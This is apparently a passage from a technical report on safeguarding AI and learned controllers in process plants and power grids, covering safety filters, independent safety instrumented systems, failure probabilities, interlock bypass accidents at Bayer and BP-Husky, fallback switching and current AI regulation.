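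Applying the barrier condition to both limits with $\gamma = 0.2$ greatly reduces these swings, to about 0.22°C either side of 25°C. The swings persist because the condition does not restrict small movements far from either limit, so the controller is as unstable there as before.

Shamseldein's two checks have a similar limitation. Groups of generators in different regions can swing against each other while the average frequency hardly changes. The second check treats all the generators as one machine, so it can't detect these swings. In a linear analysis of the normal grid, the main swing had a damping ratio of 0.0222 under PID control and 0.0098 under the learned controller, the same as with no controller. The swing would take about 6 seconds to halve under the learned controller, instead of 2.7 under PID. Shamseldein cautions that the linear analysis can't capture how the learned controller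 uses its recent history, so the controller's real effect on the swing is unknown. Tests of sudden line failures, which can set off such swings, were also inconclusive, because the power-flow software found no solution in 19 of 20 cases.

Keeping within a limit now can also cause a problem later. *District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve based on Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Hui and colleagues, 2021) studies a system that cools many buildings and can cut its electricity use when the grid is short of power. The researchers added a layer that corrected unsafe control signals during training, so that the system delivered the promised reduction. But the buildings warmed up during the reduction, and cooling them again afterwards could cause a new peak in demand. The layer covered only the reduction, so the researchers added a separate term to the reward to smooth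 the recovery.

Filters can even disturb a controller that was stable without them. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a filter can introduce repeating cycles, motion that grows without bound, or resting points away from the target. For example, a robot that heads straight for a target behind an obstacle stays safe but stops permanently short of the target, because the filter keeps cancelling the controller's forward push.

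The proposed remedy is to tune the controller and the filter together and to require stability throughout. Stability here means that a Lyapunov function, which measures distance from the target, must keep shrinking. In the server room, this condition could require each deviation to be at most 95% as large as the last. The controller that would have turned a deviation of 1°C into −1.2°C could then go no further than −0.95°C, and the swings would die out. Near a safety limit, the stability condition may conflict with the limit, in which case the designer would normally let the temperature settle more slowly rather than allow a breach.

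In simulated obstacle-avoidance tasks, the joint tuning removed resting points where the system got stuck. The method applies to linear systems with linear controllers, so it doesn't cover a neural network like Shamseldein's, which reacts to 32 past readings. Shamseldein plans to simulate the generators separately in the second check and monitor how quickly their swings fade.

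## Independent protection, human override and the rules that require them

A safety filter usually reads the same sensors as the optimiser it corrects, so one faulty thermometer can give both a wrong reading. The last barrier in a process plant, the safety instrumented system, avoids this because it has its own sensors. The optimiser also has no authority to change it.

### From the sensor to the valve

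Suppose steam heats a vessel that must stay below a certain pressure. A pressure sensor reserved for the safety system sends its reading to a logic solver, a small computer that does nothing else. When the reading reaches the limit, called the trip point, the logic solver cuts the current to a shutdown valve on the steam line. That releases the compressed air holding the valve open, and a spring closes it. A power cut or a broken wire also closes the valve, so most electrical faults stop the plant instead of leaving it unprotected. The optimiser adjusts the steam through a different valve, so the shutdown valve can still cut off the steam if that one has stuck open.

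The shutdown valve may stand idle for years, so it can seize without anyone noticing. If a part develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of $\lambda$ per year and technicians test it every $T$ years, the chance that it won't work when needed is on average about

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

because a fault found in a test has existed for half the interval on average. With yearly tests, a valve that seizes once in 80 years has a probability of failure of 0.00625. A sensor that fails dangerously once in 160 years adds 0.003125, and a logic solver that does so once in 800 years adds 0.000625. Any one of these faults disables the protection, so the whole chain fails in about 1 case in 100. Testing every six months would halve that.

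IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for process plants, sort such chains into safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
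| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The safety integrity level applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve, so an expensive logic solver achieves little if the valve sticks. A high level also doesn't mean that the engineers chose the right trip point or thought of every hazard.

### More demands, more accidents

Engineers call each occasion when the plant needs the protection a demand. With 0.1 dangerous demands a year and a 1-in-100 chance of failure, the accident rate is

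$$0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001 \text{ per year}$$

or one accident in 1,000 years. If an optimiser runs the plant closer to the limit and causes ten times as many demands, the rate becomes one in 100 years, although nobody has touched the protection. To get back to one in 1,000, the owner would need protection that fails only once in 1,000 demands, which usually requires a second sensor and a second valve.

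A small move towards the limit can increase the demand rate tenfold. Suppose a controller takes a reading every five minutes, and the readings are independent and normally distributed. At a rate of 0.1 demands a year, the trip point is about 4.8 standard deviations from the operating point. At 4.3 standard deviations, the plant reaches the trip point ten times as often. If the standard deviation is 0.5°C, the optimiser has to move the plant by only a quarter of a degree to cause this increase.

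Demands come mostly from failures such as a broken pump rather than from ordinary scatter, so the actual increase could be much smaller. An optimiser that steadies the plant could even reduce the number of demands. The owner could find out within months by counting how often the plant passes some milder threshold. Counting the demands themselves would take much longer, since ten years of records at the old rate would contain about one.

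### Faults that defeat both layers

The multiplication above is valid only if whatever causes the demand doesn't also disable the protection. Suppose the optimiser and the trip share a temperature sensor, and the sensor begins to read too low. The optimiser lets the plant overheat, and the trip doesn't respond because it sees the same low reading. If a share $s$ of demands comes from such shared faults, the accident rate is

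$$D\,\bigl[(1-s)\,p + s\bigr]$$

where $D$ is the number of demands a year and $p$ the protection's ordinary probability of failure. With $D = 0.1$, $p = 0.01$ and $s = 1\%$, there is one accident in about 500 years instead of 1,000. With $s = 10\%$, there is one in 92 years. An optimiser probably raises $s$, because it tends to use up the whole of a sensor's error, as the chiller controller did when two sensors disagreed by 2°F.

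Duplicate equipment has the same weakness. Adding a second shutdown valve like the one above, so that either can stop the steam, would cut the probability of failure from 1 in 160 to about 1 in 19,000 if the valves failed independently. But the same corrosion, or the same technician's mistake, can disable both. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, examined some 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. For shutdown valves, they suggested assuming that 12% of dangerous failures have a shared cause, up from 5% in the industry's handbook. The pair's probability of failure is about 1 in 2,800 at 5% and about 1 in 1,300 at 12%. At 12%, the second valve is still well worth having, but it reduces the risk about eightfold instead of more than a hundredfold.

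Across all the equipment types they studied, Hauge and colleagues suggested values of 11% to 20%, compared with 5% to 7% in the handbook. Some installations had no shared failures for certain equipment and others had a great many, so an average may describe a particular plant poorly.

Plants separate control from safety to very different degrees. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes four arrangements. In the strictest, the two systems have no connection, and in the next, a simple data link joins them. Integrated systems share a network and sometimes the workstation engineers use to change the programs. In a common system, control and safety run in the same logic solver. Common systems were still rare in 2017, but integrated ones were becoming more widespread. Suppliers can make integrated systems safe with separate processors and access controls, but the owner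 then has to demonstrate that control and safety are independent, which is obvious when the systems are physically separate.

A workstation shared by the control and safety systems is a greater risk when the controller is an optimiser. Anyone who can use the workstation to install a retrained controller may also be able to alter a trip point. The 61508 Association observes that plants change their control systems far more often than their safety systems, and frequent retraining would widen that difference. The optimiser can safely read the protection system's status, and should do so, but it does not need write access.

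The owner of an ordering agent can enforce its spending cap in a separate system from the program that calculates the orders. For example, a payment system could hold any order worth more than twice the past year's largest until a person approves it. The payment system would look up past orders in the company's accounts, which the agent can't edit.

### How people bypass protection

Technicians have good reasons to bypass a trip temporarily, such as testing a sensor without stopping the plant or starting a pump that a low-flow trip would otherwise keep off. Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, lists override, defeat, force and inhibit among the names for this practice. If a trip normally fails in 1 case in 100, bypassing it makes the risk 100 times higher for as long as it is off, so a total of 88 hours off, or 1% of the year, about doubles its average chance of failing.

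The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that habitual bypassing of interlocks, which are automatic blocks on unsafe steps, contributed to an explosion at a Bayer pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, on 28 August 2008. According to CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), the plant destroyed leftover methomyl, an insecticide, by feeding it slowly into a vessel of hot solvent. The methomyl broke down as it entered and released heat, which the cooling system could remove only if the vessel contained no more than about 0.5% methomyl. The interlocks were meant to keep the feed valve shut until the solvent was hot enough and circulating.

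The solvent was supposed to reach 135°C, but operators said the heater could heat it only to about 130°C. Some of them therefore bypassed the temperature interlock when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees short, opened the valve by hand and let the reaction heat it the rest of the way. This had worked many times. On the day of the explosion, the plant was restarting with a new control system. Staff had not filled the vessel with hot solvent first, operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. An upstream fault had also nearly doubled the methomyl in the feed, to as much as 40%. The vessel exploded, two employees died, and officials advised more than 40,000 people to stay indoors.

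These safety interlocks were part of the control system. Bypassing one required a password that control room operators were not supposed to have, but they bypassed it anyway. A separate safety system would have made this harder, though people can bypass those too. The lasting remedy was a heater that could reach the required temperature, because without one the interlock blocked production at every start.

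A controller trained on this plant's records could have learned the same habit. The records would have contained many starts in which the feed valve opened early and nothing went wrong, but few or none in which the vessel held no hot solvent, the condition that made an early start so dangerous.

Changing an alarm's threshold can weaken protection even if nothing is switched off. Suppose a tank's alarm sounds at 90% full, and an optimiser keeps the tank at 91% because that costs least. The alarm now sounds all day, so someone raises the threshold to 95%. If a pump then fails and the level rises by 1% a minute, operators get five minutes' warning of an overflow instead of ten.

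Each bypass should have a time limit, after which the protection comes back on automatically. A second person should approve the bypass, someone should watch a local gauge while it is in place, and the incoming shift should be told about it. At the Bayer plant, the night shift didn't tell the day shift that it had started feeding the vessel, and CSB concluded that proper handovers would most likely have prevented the accident. Where an optimiser is running, a bypass should also automatically move the plant to a wider safety margin, because a demand that would normally cause a shutdown could now cause an accident.

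### Minutes, alarms and the operator

An operator who responds to an alarm is also a layer of protection, but a weak one. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) credits the basic version, an alarm and a person who takes the right action, with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10, which is the bottom of the range for SIL 1.

The Bayer explosion shows why the credit is so small. The high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m., eight minutes before the vessel exploded. The operator switched the cooling to full. He also suspected a blocked vent pipe, a common problem on the old vessel, and asked two colleagues to check it. Those two colleagues were the only people killed. An automatic shutdown at 10:25 might not have saved the vessel, because the reaction was already sustaining itself, but it would not have required anyone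 to approach the vessel. The interlock that could have prevented the explosion had been off since before the feed began at 4 a.m.

Too many alarms can slow an operator's response further. On 20 September 2022, naphtha, a flammable liquid, overflowed into the fuel-gas system of the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. Two brothers who worked there released it from a drum onto the ground, and the vapour caught fire, killing them both. The control room received 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the fire, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*. AIHA (2024), an occupational health association, reported 281 alarms in the worst ten minutes. A person can respond to about ten in that time.

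CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) counts 765 alarms in the last 75 minutes, or one every six seconds. The most frequent alarm signalled high flow from a processing unit into the drum that was filling with liquid. It sounded 22 times in one minute, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The operators had also temporarily silenced two high-level alarms on a tower that was filling with naphtha. They left the valve feeding the tower open until almost 20 minutes after the fire began.

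The refinery's monthly alarm statistics had looked acceptable for most of 2022. The industry guideline, ISA 18.2, allows a control room to be flooded with alarms for less than 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days. But 1% of a month is about seven hours, which can all fall on one shift. According to CSB, the refinery's new owner now also analyses alarm floods daily and reviews every time a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

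Automatic action is safer whenever conditions in the plant change faster than people can respond. In the earlier cooling example, an operator had three minutes between a pump failure and the temperature limit. Someone who takes one minute to notice, two to find the cause and one to act is too late, even when nothing else needs attention. An automatic trip takes seconds and works without anyone identifying the cause.

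This argument assumes that switching off is safe, which is usually true of a heated vessel but not of a power grid. The data centres in Virginia disturbed the grid when they automatically protected their own servers. People are better suited to slower decisions, such as whether to restart, change a limit or approve a bypass, because these require knowing why something happened.

### Switching back to the fallback controller

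Switching off an optimiser can itself upset the plant. Suppose the optimiser holds a steam valve at 62% open and the fallback is a PID controller. With a gap $e$ of 2°C and $K_p = 5$, the proportional part of its output is 10. If the integral part, built up from past gaps, is still at 30 from the last time the controller ran, the total is 40, and the valve jumps from 62% to 40% at the moment of the switch. To prevent this, the control system keeps setting the integral part $I$ to

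$$I = u_{\text{opt}} - K_p\,e$$

while the optimiser is running, where $u_{\text{opt}}$ is the optimiser's output. Here that is 52, so the valve stays at 62% and the PID controller adjusts it from there. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

The setpoint needs similar care. If the optimiser was running a room at 24.7°C and the fallback aims for 23.5°C, an immediate change would push the fans and valves to their limits. Moving the setpoint by 0.1°C a minute is gentler and takes 12 minutes, but it is the wrong choice if the system switched because the room is overheating. Even a gradual handover to conventional rules, as in Google's cooling system, doesn't help if a bad sensor caused the problem and the fallback reads the same sensor.

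Fallbacks can also coincide. If 50 sites rent the same optimiser over the internet and the service fails, all 50 switch to their fallback controllers at once. If each site then draws 10 MW more, demand on the grid jumps by 500 MW, which no site's own tests would have revealed.

Operators get out of practice when they rarely run the plant themselves. If an optimiser is off for 1% of the year and five crews share the shifts, each crew gets about 17 hours of practice a year, much of it during disturbances. The Bayer restart shows how much familiarity matters. Managers decided that staff didn't need full training for the methomyl unit because they had used the new control system on another unit. Some readings had changed units, for example from percentage full to gallons, and operators attached paper conversion charts to the console. One told investigators that they had been "pretty much guessing"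 at some settings. Scheduled hours with the optimiser switched off would preserve the skill but reduce the savings.

### What is binding and what is advice

The two IEC standards are binding only where a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. British inspectors, for example, expect control and safety functions to be independent "wherever reasonably practicable", according to HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*.

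In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from five other countries published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which advises operators of essential services on using AI in systems that control physical equipment. It recommends that every process using AI be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, that operators log the AI's inputs and outputs, and that staff keep their manual skills. It also states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems.

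CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. The Yokkaichi and Fadhili plants give AI more control than that, since their learned controllers move valves on their own, with conventional safety systems beneath them. Requiring an operator to approve each valve movement would defeat the purpose of such controllers, and a tired operator might approve nearly everything. The agencies' advice to set thresholds at which a person must intervene suits these plants better. The advice is all voluntary, and neither Japan nor Saudi Arabia took part in producing it.

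Standards bodies have moved slowly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. A plant with an AI optimiser above a conventional trip belongs to the last category, which is the easiest to justify because nobody has to prove that the AI is safe by itself. Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* explains that the report offers guidance and imposes no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will have several parts. ISO/IEC proposed Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects. Comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

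NERC has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time power grid operations, and the American Public Power Association has summarised it. The white paper is not binding, unlike NERC's reliability standards.

The EU AI Act is binding, but its main duties for infrastructure have not yet begun. Annex III classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The duties for high-risk AI, which include risk management, logging and human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July moved the date for these systems to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).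 The amendment delayed the duties so that the necessary standards and support would be ready first, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

Even then, many optimisers may fall outside the high-risk class, which, as Lewis Silkin points out, doesn't cover every AI system in critical infrastructure. As adopted in 2024, the Act defined a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Its preamble described infrastructure safety components more narrowly, as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. An AI that monitors water pressure for signs of a burst pipe would fit that description. An optimiser that schedules the pumps to save electricity might not, even though an error in its schedule could also burst a pipe.

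None of these documents sets rules for purchasing agents or for the combined effect of several companies' optimisers. The closest binding rules, such as Britain's random delay for car chargers and the ban on price-fixing agreements, were not written for AI. A retailer's purchasing agent that doubles the swings in its supplier's orders breaks none of these rules, so the supplier has to rely on any order limits it can negotiate into the contract.
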